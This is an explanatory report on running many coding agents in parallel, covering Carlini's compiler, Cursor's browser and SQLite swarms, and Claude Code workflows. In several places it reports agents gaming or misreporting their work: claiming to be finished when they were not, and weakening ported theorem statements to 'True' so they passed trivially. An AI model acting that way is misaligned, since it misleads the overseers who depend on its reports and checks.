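The bill also excludes Carlini's own time, most of which went into tests, scripts and the way the harness reported results. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who pointed out that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way forward when all 16 agents got stuck.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

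At first the work was easy to divide because the test suites contained hundreds of small programs, and each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different small open-source project, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua, and tried to get it to compile.

Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which Carlini calls "one giant task". Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 15 of the 16 agents added nothing. The locks didn't prevent this, perhaps because a lock only works if two agents give the same task the same name. Even a perfect lock would have left 15 agents with nothing to do, because they couldn't find the later bugs until the first was fixed.

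Suppose the kernel would expose 48 bugs, and each takes an hour to find and fix. If all the agents see the same bug until it is fixed, the job takes 48 hours however many agents there are, and 16 agents use 768 agent-hours. If each agent can see a different bug, 16 agents finish in 3 hours and use 48 agent-hours.

### Using GCC to separate the bugs

Carlini's solution relied on GCC, which can already compile Linux correctly. A compiler translates a C program one file at a time, and a linker then joins the results, so some files can come from one compiler and the rest from another. Carlini wrote a test harness that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler's files were fine. If it broke, the problem was in those files, and the harness could narrow it down by giving some of them back to GCC.

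In a small example with 12 files, the new compiler gets files 3 and 10 wrong. Three agents each start by compiling four files with the new compiler and the other eight with GCC. After a failure, the agent tests half of the suspect files.

| Agent | First test | Second test | Third test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 6, 8: fails | 1, 3: fails | 1: works | File 3 |
| B | 2, 7, 10, 11: fails | 2, 7: works | 10: fails | File 10 |
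| C | 4, 5, 9, 12: works | | | No fault, so draw new files |

Agents A and B now have different bugs to fix. Without GCC, both might have seen only a crash caused by file 3. They could still end up fixing the same bug if one mistake in the compiler affected both files, but this should happen much less often.

Repeatedly halving the set of suspect files finds a faulty one quickly, even on the real kernel. The x86-64 build in harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) had 2,844 C files. If the new compiler compiled a random tenth of them, about 284, an agent could find a single faulty file in at most nine further tests.

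After this, some pairs of files still failed together even though each worked when GCC compiled the other. For example, one file might pass a small number to another without clearing the unused part of its memory slot, while the second file works only if that part is clear. If GCC always clears that part and never relies on it being clear, compiling either file with GCC hides the bug.

Halving can't find such a pair once it separates the two files. Suppose files 2 and 9 fail only together, and an agent compiles files 2, 6, 9 and 12 with the new compiler. The kernel fails, but it works when the new compiler gets just 2 and 6, or just 9 and 12. Carlini used delta debugging, a method that keeps removing pieces from a failing case for as long as it still fails. The agent can drop file 6 and then file 12, and the kernel still fails. Dropping either remaining file makes it work, so the fault must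 come from 2 and 9 together. Random draws also catch pairs less often than single files, because a draw that gives the new compiler a tenth of the files includes any given file 10% of the time, but any given pair only about 1% of the time.

### How the verifier affects what can run in parallel

Carlini replaced a verifier that gave every agent the same failure with one that could test any set of files separately. The kernel and the compiler's bugs stayed the same, so whether a task can be divided can depend on how its results are checked, as well as on the task itself. Here a person devised the division, and it required an existing compiler that could already compile the whole kernel.

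A reference program may not be enough to let agents work in parallel. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes using Opus 4.6 to write a program that predicts patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma had an established program, CLASS, as a reference, but still chose a single main agent that could start subagents when needed. A small error in how the program models the early universe can shift every later result, so debugging means tracing causes through the whole chain. In a few days, the agent got within 1% of CLASS on the main outputs, though not in every regime. Mishra-Sharma didn't try a parallel team. One might have worked if CLASS could supply correct inputs for each stage, much as GCC compiled the rest of the kernel.

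Carlini also warns that the verifier must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which parallel agents had to port CompCert, a C compiler, and its proofs from one proof-checking system, Rocq, to another, Lean. CompCert comes with a computer-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as the original C code requires.

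The researchers split the project into 166 units, but Wang and colleagues stress that giving agents different modules doesn't make their work independent. If one agent mistranslates a shared definition, others will build on the mistake. The agents therefore translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. Separate agents then compared the translation with the original, and their first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that had become "True", which is trivial to prove. The project had built without errors because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem is the intended one.

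The agents started on most of the proofs in parallel only after repeated rounds of review and repair. They finished all 4,908 recorded proof obligations, and the main port took about six weeks. One expert directed the work. Of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents, 88.8% concerned workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction.

### Reviews of Claude's compiler

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM and its C compiler Clang, read the code and its history. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) calls the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", the sort a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He found nothing novel in it, but considered it real progress that AI could keep a whole system coherent instead of just writing individual functions.

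According to Lattner, the first major commit already contained the compiler's basic architecture. This helps explain how 16 agents could manage without an orchestrator. Much of the design was in place before most of the parallel work began, and it followed LLVM and GCC conventions that the model already knew well. Yan worried that parallel agents make conflicting decisions that nobody has written down, but with a textbook design, each agent can guess what the others will do. The Shape of Code blog suggests that people probably specified the interfaces between the compiler's stages in detail. Carlini says the instructions covered some aspects of the design but not how to implement them, but the full prompts aren't public.

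Lattner's main criticism is that several design choices seem aimed at passing the tests, so the compiler probably won't generalise well beyond them. John Regehr investigated a similar question using two tools, built by his research group, that test compilers with random programs. Earlier tests by others had found that the compiler silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr (2026) had OpenAI's Codex fix the bugs as they came up. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 further tests with each tool found no more wrong results.

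This is good evidence that the architecture wasn't hopelessly tied to its original tests, at least for the kinds of C code these tools generate. The bugs were basic ones that a programmer might make without reading the C standard carefully. Regehr was impressed "at some level", but thinks people who work on production compilers wouldn't find this one useful even as a prototype.

The compiler did worse in other tests. Harshanu.space found that it compiled all 2,844 kernel files without an error, but the x86-64 build then failed with 40,784 linking errors. Carlini's demonstration may have worked because it used GCC's assembler and linker. SQLite built with Claude's compiler gave correct answers but took over two hours on a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds with unoptimised GCC, making it 737 times slower. A single query took nearly all of that time, and the rest of the benchmark was roughly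 ten times slower than with GCC. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, gives a more typical figure. Using Claude's compiler instead of GCC cut performance by more than 70% on average across eight standard benchmark programs.

### A cheaper compiler from a tree of agents

In the closest thing to a repetition, Huang, Liang and colleagues at Hong Kong Polytechnic University had agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash write another C compiler in Rust from scratch (*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, 2026). The work took 123.4 hours and 1,019 completed agent sessions. The tokens cost $44.38, about 1/450 of what Carlini's project cost. The compiler has about 220,000 lines of Rust, twice as many as Claude's.

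The new compiler passed all 220 cases in one standard test suite and could compile SQLite. On 100 random programs from one of Regehr's tools, it initially passed 61 and silently miscompiled six. After repairs it passed 93, and the other seven timed out even when compiled with Clang. Huang and colleagues don't report compiling Linux, which was the hardest part of Carlini's project, so the costs of the two projects aren't directly comparable.

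Their system also divides the work differently. Manager agents split it by folder, delegate the parts to other agents, and review their changes. The low cost might come from this arrangement, the cheaper model or the easier target, and a single run isn't enough to separate their effects. Huang and colleagues plan to compare this kind of delegation with a flat team in a controlled experiment.

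## Cursor's coding swarms: a browser and a database built by a tree of agents

Carlini's 16 agents worked without an orchestrator. Cursor tried a similar setup with 20 agents but couldn't make it work. It switched to a tree in which planning agents delegate to further planning agents, much as people do in HCH, and separate workers write the code. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, used successive versions of this system to build a web browser and then a database. Lin describes the browser briefly in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and more fully in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026).

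### From one agent to an overloaded manager

Lin began in late 2025 with a single agent, Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote a detailed plan for a browser engine. Lin kept telling it to "keep going". It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of its task and often reported success far too early. Lin then had the agent draw up a graph of the major tasks and their dependencies, and started agents by hand on those that could run in parallel. This produced more code but not much better results, because the agents couldn't communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole. After a switch to OpenAI's models, the harness could build a simple browser without support for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. A complete browser would have taken one agent far too long.

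In Cursor's first design for many agents, all agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file. Each agent had to lock the file while it checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or edited the file without it. Even when locking worked, 20 agents got through only as much work as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

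A single lock can do this by itself, because only one agent can hold it at a time. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction f of the time it spends on a task, the group can finish tasks at most 1/f times as fast as one agent. If f is a third, the limit is the output of three agents, whether the group has 20 agents or 200. Carlini's locks probably worked better because each one covered a single task, so agents didn't have to queue.

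Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but with nobody in charge, agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts of the browser.

In the next design, a planner wrote the whole plan, an executor took charge of carrying it out and started workers, and a judge decided at the end whether to run another round. Separating these roles solved many of the coordination problems, but every round lasted as long as its slowest worker, as in Anthropic's 2025 Research system. Planning everything in advance also meant an agent heading in the wrong direction could continue until the next round.

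Cursor therefore dropped the planner and let the executor plan as it went, without waiting for all the workers. It also removed the judge to keep the system simple. The executor now had to plan, explore the code, start tasks, check on workers, review and edit their code, merge it, and decide when the project was finished. It started to pause at random, stop running agents, write code itself, and claim that it had finished when it hadn't. Lin attributed this behavior to the executor having too many jobs at once.

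### Planners, subplanners and workers

The design that lasted splits the executor's job in two. A root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It studies the current state of the browser and creates specific tasks. If part of the project is big enough to need its own planning, the root planner starts a subplanner to take full charge of it, and the subplanner can start subplanners of its own.

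Workers pick up the tasks, and each works on its own copy of the code without communicating with other workers or planners. When a worker finishes, it writes a single handoff describing what it did and any concerns, surprises or departures from the instructions. The harness sends the handoff up the tree, only to the planner that created the task.

A planner receives each handoff as a new message, and it can then look at the latest code and create more tasks while other workers are still busy. One slow worker delays only the work that depends on it.

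*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview about the browser, includes a screenshot of one of these trees. This tree was responsible for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. After almost 46 hours, it had 9 planners and 111 tasks under way, and workers had finished 232 tasks. One subplanner was in charge of reading style sheets, and another of working out which rules apply to which parts of a page. The workers' tasks were much narrower, such as fixing how the code handled one kind of name. At the peak, several of these trees ran on separate machines, each with about 300 agents, for a total of around 2,000.

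Workers can't ask each other when something will be ready, so they sometimes use a temporary substitute. One agent needed a JavaScript engine while others were still writing one, so it added an existing engine, QuickJS, intending to replace it later. A substitute like this lets two dependent pieces of work overlap, but someone has to replace it afterwards.

### Removing the integrator and accepting some errors

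Cursor's system originally had an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of every worker's changes and merged them. Cursor meant it to stop hundreds of workers from trying to merge at once, but it became a bottleneck. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. If an integrator took a minute over each, it could handle only 60 an hour, and adding workers would make the queue longer. Cursor removed the integrator and let workers merge their own changes.

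Requiring every commit to be completely correct caused a similar problem. A single typo could stop the code from compiling for everyone. Workers then left their own tasks to fix it, and many got in each other's way. Cursor instead let small errors through and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady.

Suppose agents make 1,000 commits an hour, 1 in 50 introduces an error, and each error takes six minutes to fix. If all other work stops during each fix, 1,000 commits bring 20 errors and two hours of stoppages, so the system runs at a third of its full speed. If the other agents keep working, an average of two errors are open at any moment, and that average doesn't grow over time. But if the errors appear at random, the code is free of errors only about 14% of the time (e⁻²).

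So this method suits a project that nobody needs to use until the end. Lin suggests that an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and fix what is broken in it before a release.

### How well the browser worked

Lin reported in a January post that the browser, named FastRender, had over 1 million lines of code in 1,000 files after close to a week. Others counted up to 3 million lines, though the counts may not include the same things. The project had nearly 30,000 commits by late January. Even if the agents had made all of them in that week, they would have averaged about 180 an hour, far below the peak.

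Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The project's automatic checks were also failing, and none of the 100 most recent commits compiled cleanly. The browser may have worked earlier, since 100 commits could span as little as six minutes at the agents' peak rate, and the agents were allowed to leave errors behind. But Cursor had announced the result without a version that other people could run.

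Cursor soon added build instructions, and the programmer Willison followed them and got a working browser window (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. In the later interview, Lin loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but a little slow. JavaScript didn't work, because an agent had switched it off while the engine was unfinished.

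The browser also wasn't built entirely from scratch. Besides QuickJS, the agents had copied in Taffy, a library that handles two kinds of page layout, and modified it. Lin blamed the instructions, which hadn't specified which libraries to avoid. The instructions for a later run did, and that run also reorganised the code into many self-contained packages. The code was badly broken during the change but worked again within days. Agents then spent much less time waiting for it to compile, and throughput rose severalfold.

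Specialists were more impressed that the agents had built a browser at all than by its code. Oliver Medhurst, a software engineer who used to work at Mozilla, called the code "incredibly bloated" in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* and pointed out that two other browser projects, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines each. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The firm sells code analysis, so it has a reason to find problems, but it used the same scoring model that it uses for clients. It estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a codebase that scores 4 out of 5.

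Cursor presented the browser as an experiment. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026).

The critic embedding-shapes then built a rival browser with one Codex agent. After three days it had 20,000 lines of Rust and no outside Rust libraries. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it displayed his blog with everything in the right place except for a missing image. The comparison isn't controlled, because a skilled person directed the agent throughout, whereas nobody could steer Lin's agents once a run had started, and FastRender aimed to cover much more of what a browser does. But the small browser shows how little code it takes to display a page, so a million lines are poor evidence of progress.

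### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes how Cursor redesigned its harness and compared it with the old one, this time with a proper score. The agents in each harness had to write a version of the SQLite database in Rust. They had SQLite's 835-page manual but not its source code, its tests, a working copy or internet access.

Cursor graded the results by the share of queries the new database answered correctly in sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents didn't know the suite existed, so they had to rely on the manual, the Rust compiler's error messages and tests of their own. In this respect the project was harder than Carlini's compiler, whose agents could run the test suites as they worked. Cursor's staff checked the code afterwards for cheating and for signs that the agents had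 built only the parts the tests cover.

Each harness ran the task with four combinations of models: GPT-5.5 in every role, Grok 4.5 in every role, and either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 as planner with Cursor's cheaper model, Composer 2.5, as worker. After four hours, runs with the new harness scored between 73% and 85%, and runs with the old one scored between 11% and 77%. The new harness did better with every combination, and all four of its runs later reached 100%.

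With Fable 5 as planner, the old harness also eventually passed the whole suite, and with Opus 4.8 it reached 97%. For these two combinations, the new harness mainly saved time and produced less code. The Fable run produced 64,305 lines of "engine code" on the old harness and 9,908 on the new one. Lin doesn't define engine code, so these totals may leave out a lot of the code.

The scores at four hours are also a little arbitrary, because some runs built broad foundations and scored low for hours before a late jump, while others finished one area early and then levelled off. Lin advises readers to look at trends, and appears to report only one run for each combination and harness.

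A perfect score shows only that the database answers the suite's queries correctly. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), an outside analysis, notes that the suite doesn't test recovery after a crash, several programs using the same file, or the interface through which most programs use SQLite. The code Cursor published, from a separate run with Opus 4.8, lacks that interface and has no protection against two programs writing to the same file at once.

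According to the analysis, SQLite also suits a swarm unusually well because the manual answers almost every question about what the program should do. In most companies, working out what to build is a large part of the job. The models had also probably seen SQLite's source code in training, since it is public and famous, and the experiment couldn't remove that advantage.

### Seventy thousand merge conflicts

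The old harness's problems are clearest in the two Grok 4.5 runs. Cursor paused the old harness's run before the two-hour mark because the run was getting worse.

| Grok 4.5 | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
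| Packages | 54 | 9 |
| Test score after four hours | (paused) | 80% |

The old run had roughly one conflict per commit. If the new run kept up its early pace, it made about 2,000 commits in four hours, with at most one conflict for every two commits. The conflict rate would then have fallen by at least half, but most of the drop in total conflicts came from making far fewer commits. Much of the old run's activity was agents redoing and overwriting each other's work.

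Lin says that the new system can peak at around 1,000 commits a second, and that Cursor wrote its own version control software because git couldn't keep up. The new Grok run averaged about eight commits a minute, so the capacity for more commits doesn't explain its success.

Lin told Willison that most commits in the browser project had no conflicts, because the planners gave agents separate areas to work on. The old SQLite run made commits more than 30 times as fast as the browser swarm did at its peak, on a smaller program whose parts depend closely on each other. It also had a different model in charge. Any of these differences might explain why the SQLite run had more conflicts, but Cursor didn't test them separately.

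*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges from real projects and found a conflict rate of 19.8% between parallel changes by the same coding agent. About 42% of the conflicts involved whole files, for example because one change deleted a file that the other edited. The 19.8% rate suggests that parallel agents often make conflicting changes in ordinary use too, though it isn't directly comparable with Cursor's conflicts per commit.

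### Who decides a shared question

The old Grok run's 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL, the language in which people write database queries. Different planners had designed the same component without knowing about each other, which Lin calls "split-brain" design. Cursor's new harness has repairs for this and several other coordination failures:

| Failure | Repair | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
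| Two planners design the same thing separately | Planners make design decisions before they delegate, and make sure no two branches decide the same question | The planner above both branches |
| Planners keep undoing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared design documents, and a reconciler merges documents that contradict each other | The reconciler |
| Workers overwrite each other's edits, or abandon their own | A neutral agent resolves each merge conflict | The neutral agent |
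| Popular files keep growing and attract conflicts | Workers flag the file, and an outside agent splits it while the system blocks new commits to it | One agent decides how to split it; afterwards fewer agents share each file |
| Agents won't change core code, even when it needs changing | Any agent may change it and leave a comment explaining why | The agent that makes the change |

Suppose one planner handles queries, another handles storage, and both need a way to represent a missing value. Ideally, the planner above them chooses the representation before they start. If it doesn't, each may write its own choice into a design document, and the reconciler then merges the documents. Any code that depends on the decision references the document that records it, and the compiler checks these references, so agents working on queries or storage can find the code that has to change.

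In each of the first three repairs, a single agent decides a shared question. The planner decides in advance, while the reconciler and the neutral agent decide after other agents have disagreed. This fits Yan's warning about agents making conflicting decisions, although Yan wanted to avoid the problem by having only one agent write code. Cursor lets many agents write code and appoints one to decide where their work overlaps.

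Splitting an overgrown file works differently because it leaves agents less to disagree about. Agents can also change core code without prior approval. When one changes a function that 30 other agents rely on, their code stops compiling. Each of them then looks up the error, finds the comment and adapts its own code.

The neutral agent resembles the integrator that Cursor had removed from the browser swarm, but it handles only changes that conflict, whereas the integrator had to handle every change. Workers had been bad at resolving these conflicts because that required stopping to absorb the other agent's context. Cursor had changed its mind since January, when Lin wrote that workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

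Other additions share information without giving any agent new authority. The "Field Guide" is a folder of notes that the agents write for each other, and the harness gives its index to every new agent. The agents choose what goes in but have to keep it within a set number of lines. They are meant to record surprises, since a model can already predict the rest. Cursor also uses several kinds of reviewer. Some see everything the worker did, some see only its output, and some see only the codebase. Yan found that a reviewer works best without the writer's context, but Lin found that no single view catches everything and a mixture works better.

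Lin suspects that the reviews did a lot to keep quality up. The experiment can't confirm this, because the new harness introduced all the changes together. To find out which changes mattered, Cursor would have to remove them one at a time, as Fourney and colleagues did with Magentic-One.

### What drove the cost

The four main runs with the new harness cost between $1,339 and $10,565. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reads the other totals from Cursor's charts:

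| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Most of the difference comes from the workers, which cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the Opus run. The planners cost about $1,190 and $930, respectively. Lin's explanation is that a large project needs the best models at only a few moments, mainly when an agent divides the work or makes a design decision, and that cheaper models can then follow detailed instructions.

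By The Decoder's figures, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus run 2.6 billion. If workers used about 90% of the tokens in both, the GPT-5.5 workers cost 23 times as much because they used 5.7 times as many tokens at about 4 times the price. Using fewer tokens therefore saved at least as much as using cheaper workers, though The Decoder attributes the difference in worker costs almost entirely to the models' prices. Lin doesn't explain why the GPT-5.5 run needed so many tokens.

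The choice of planner can also affect how much the workers cost. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it planned so briefly that its planning cost slightly less. Its workers then cost over $1,300, more than three times as much as the workers under Opus, although both runs used the same worker model. Perhaps the shorter plans left more for the workers to figure out, but one run with each planner isn't enough to tell.

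Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It makes Composer 2.5, and SpaceX, which offers Grok, has bought Cursor's parent company, so the three cheapest runs all used models that the group sells. Cursor wanted to include OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model went into "runaway spirals" in the new harness. Cursor used GPT-5.5 rather than adjust the prompts for one model. That choice was reasonable, but the spirals show that the harness doesn't work equally well with every strong model.

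### Small contexts or parallel work?

Lin suspects that swarms scale well mainly because each agent has a small context, and less because agents work in parallel. An agent that builds a whole database alone has to keep the overall plan in its context while it works on a detail, such as how to round a number. As its context fills up, it either loses track of the plan or does worse work on the detail. In the swarm, planners never see most of the details, and workers never need the whole plan.

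The SQLite experiment can't test this. The old harness also gave planners and workers separate contexts, and its Grok run still collapsed. The two harnesses differed mostly in how agents coordinated. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", at $5,153 and $20,057, but graded those runs only informally. They probably weren't single-agent runs either, since Lin describes the code from the Opus run as the swarm's output. "On their own" seems to mean that one model filled every role.

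A better test would run the same tree with only one agent active at a time. If small contexts are what matters, the run should take longer but produce an equally good result.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to this. Agents built whole programs, either alone or with up to 20 subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, using subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. A single agent with the same budget did at least as well.

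Lyu and colleagues looked into why subagents helped more on hard tasks. To test the effect of small contexts, they compared a single agent working in one long conversation with a chain of agents that each started with an empty context and took over the existing code. Neither setup ran agents in parallel. The chain made faster early progress on all three programs they tried, with both generations of models. With the newer model, it finished clearly ahead on one of them, a tool for showing differences between files.

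This is decent evidence for part of Lin's claim, since fresh contexts helped even without parallel work. But the evidence is stronger for early progress than for the final result, and the researchers chose the three programs because single agents had done badly on them.

Another cause they found, which has little to do with contexts, is that single agents often stopped once their own checks passed, even though many hidden tests still failed. On a tool for managing database structures, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests, and a team with subagents passed 77%. Telling the single agent in one sentence to first explore how the original program behaves raised its score to 75%, at a fraction of the team's cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone without that instruction, and subagents added only 2 points.

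The structure of the code seems to matter as well. Teams wrote more files and shorter functions than single agents. In long runs at equal cost, the team finished clearly ahead on the program where the single agent had put nearly everything in one file. The gap was small or reversed where the single agent had divided its code into modules. Lyu and colleagues observed this difference in structure but didn't test whether it caused the higher scores.

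Splitting work into small contexts also increases the total number of tokens taken in, because each subagent needs some of the same background, as *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out. Suppose a project has ten parts, each with 20,000 tokens of detail, plus 10,000 tokens of shared background. A single agent would end up with 210,000 tokens in its context. Ten subagents would hold at most 30,000 each but take in 300,000 in total.

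So Lin is probably right that small contexts help, but they are one reason among several, and better models need the help less. None of this evidence covers hundreds of agents. At that scale, parallel work clearly saves time, at least. Cursor turned to it because one agent would have taken too long to build a browser.

### Coordinators in Cursor's product

Cursor has since turned the idea into a product. *Introducing Projects* (Robbins and Lindh, September 2026) describes a coordinator that writes no code and can direct thousands of subagents over several months. It reports that new users merge 30% more pull requests, and that people who mainly use Projects merge six times as many. People with a lot of easily divided work may be the most likely to use Projects, so these figures don't show how much it contributes. The figures also count changes without measuring their value, and the old SQLite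 run produced many changes.

Since November, several people have been able to share a project, each with their own coordinator, and the coordinators can talk to each other. Khandelwal, in *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*, gives the example of an engineer adding reviews to a product page while a designer redesigns it. The coordinators notice the overlap and arrange for the reviews to go straight into the new design. Workers in the browser swarm never communicated with each other, and planners in the SQLite swarm needed a reconciler when they disagreed. In a shared project, the coordinators have to reach agreement themselves, and Cursor hasn't published how often they do.

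## Claude Code workflows and the port of Bun to Rust

Cursor's planners decide what to delegate as they go. In Claude Code, the model can also write the whole plan in advance as a short program that ordinary software then runs. The best-documented example is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

### From side questions to teams

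In June 2025 Yan described Claude Code's subagents as helpers that only answered questions. They could already run in parallel. *Claude Code* (2025), a user's blog post from that month, gives a two-sentence prompt that sends four of them to explore different folders of a codebase. According to Claude Fast, users could define their own specialised subagents from July 2025.

Anthropic added agent teams in February 2026 and dynamic workflows in May. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* compares the three by who holds the plan:

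| | Subagents | Agent teams | Dynamic workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chooses the next step | The main agent, turn by turn | A lead agent, turn by turn | A script |
| Where intermediate results go | The main agent's context window | A shared task list | Variables in the script |
| Usual size | A few tasks at a time | A handful of long-running agents | Dozens to hundreds of agents |

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic also let subagents start other subagents, up to five levels deep. It spent the next six weeks limiting this delegation. According to Anthropic's release notes for early July, agents had become less likely to pass their entire task on to another subagent. On July 17, Anthropic limited each session to 200 subagents to stop "runaway delegation loops". A day or so later, it instructed Claude to start subagents only if the user asked, and not to treat a request for thoroughness as a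 reason to start them, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026). Anthropic had faced a similar problem with the early lead agents in its Research feature.

On July 21 Anthropic turned nesting off by default. Three days later it allowed three levels, and in August it removed the limit of 200. The release that restored nesting also introduced Claude Opus 5. Anthropic may have loosened the limits because the new model was better, but it gave no reason in the release notes.

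The limits first reported for Claude Code have therefore changed in part. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives the current ones for subagents outside workflows.

| Limit | As first reported | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once in a workflow | 16 | 16 by default, adjustable from 1 to 256 |
| Agents in one workflow run | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Levels of subagents below the main agent | 5 | 3 by default, adjustable |
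| Subagents at once outside workflows | No limit | 20 by default, adjustable |

Most workflows should be far smaller than this. Claude Code advises the model to aim for fewer than 10 agents unless the user chooses another size.

Since August, Claude can also start a "fork" by default, a subagent that begins with a copy of the entire conversation and so has context that a task description might leave out. Forks meet Yan's first demand, that agents share their full history, but not the second, because two forks working at the same time can't see each other's new decisions.

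### How a dynamic workflow runs

Suppose a user wants to replace an old date library in 200 files. Claude writes a script in JavaScript, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
files = agent("List every file that uses the old date library")

for each file, with up to 16 agents at a time:
    change  = agent("Switch {file} to the new library")
    reviews = at the same time:
                  agent("Find bugs in this change: {change}")
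                  agent("Find bugs in this change: {change}")
    agent("Fix these problems in {file}: {reviews}")

repeat up to 5 times:
    errors = agent("Build the program and list the errors by file")
    if there are no errors, stop
    for each file with errors:
        agent("Fix these errors in {file}")

return the number of files changed and any remaining errors
```

The user can read the script before approving it. Claude Code then runs it in the background, and each call to `agent` starts a subagent. The script can't open files or run commands, so even building the program requires an agent. The script can require an answer in a fixed format, such as a list of file names, and Claude Code has the subagent try again if the answer doesn't fit.

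The script passes each review straight to the agent that needs it, and only the last line returns to the main agent. With ordinary subagents, every handoff would enter the main agent's context window. Four handoffs for each of 200 files, at 300 tokens per handoff, would add up to 240,000 tokens.

The first loop has a serial depth of three sessions, because each file needs writing, reviewing and fixing in that order. The loop has 800 sessions in total, so if they all take equally long, 16 agents need at least the time of 50 sessions (800 / 16). The limit on the number of agents therefore matters much more than the depth. With 64 agents, the minimum falls to 13.

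A loop in code also reaches every file and gives each one two reviewers, whereas Cursor's overloaded executor stopped early and claimed that it had finished. An individual agent in a workflow can still falsely report success, so the script includes the reviews and the build.

This is a workflow in Schluntz and Zhang's sense, except that a model writes the code, after seeing the task.

### What a fixed plan gives up

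An orchestrator that reads every handoff can change its instructions as it goes. If the tenth file shows that the new library treats time zones differently, the orchestrator can warn the agents working on the other 190 files. The script above would keep sending the same instructions, so each agent would have to discover the problem itself and might solve it differently. Claude could have the script stop after every 20 files and ask an agent whether the instructions need to change. That restores some judgment, but the next batch can't start until the slowest of the 20 files is done.

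Users can't steer the plan during a run. Anthropic suggests making each stage a separate workflow if someone needs to approve the results between stages. A user can also stop a run, edit the script and relaunch it. Claude Code then goes through the agents in the order they started and reuses their saved results until it reaches one that failed or whose instructions have changed. It reruns that agent and all the later ones, even those that had finished. Scripts can't read the clock or draw random numbers, because a relaunched run has to make the same calls.

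OpenAI's Codex can also run subagents in parallel. Google's Swarm leaves more of the coordination to the agents, which share a message board, whereas the agents in the script above never communicate with each other.

### Bun before the port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail how Jarred Sumner ported Bun. Claude Code runs on Bun, which Sumner created and Anthropic bought in December 2025. He therefore works for the company whose tools he describes, and he had early access to its Claude Fable 5 model.

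In Zig, programmers must free memory themselves. Bun also contains a JavaScript engine that frees its own memory automatically, and combining the two made it easy to introduce mistakes, which caused memory leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner chose a mechanical port, in which each Zig file becomes a Rust file that does the same thing in the same way. He didn't expect it to work at first.

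### Why the lifetimes came first

A struct is a record with named fields. For example, a struct for a web request might have one field for its address and another that points to its connection. In Zig, the pointer doesn't show which part of the program has to free the connection's memory, but in Rust, the field's type has to show whether the request owns the connection, shares it or only borrows it. If the connection is borrowed, the type also needs a lifetime, the period during which the borrowed memory stays valid.

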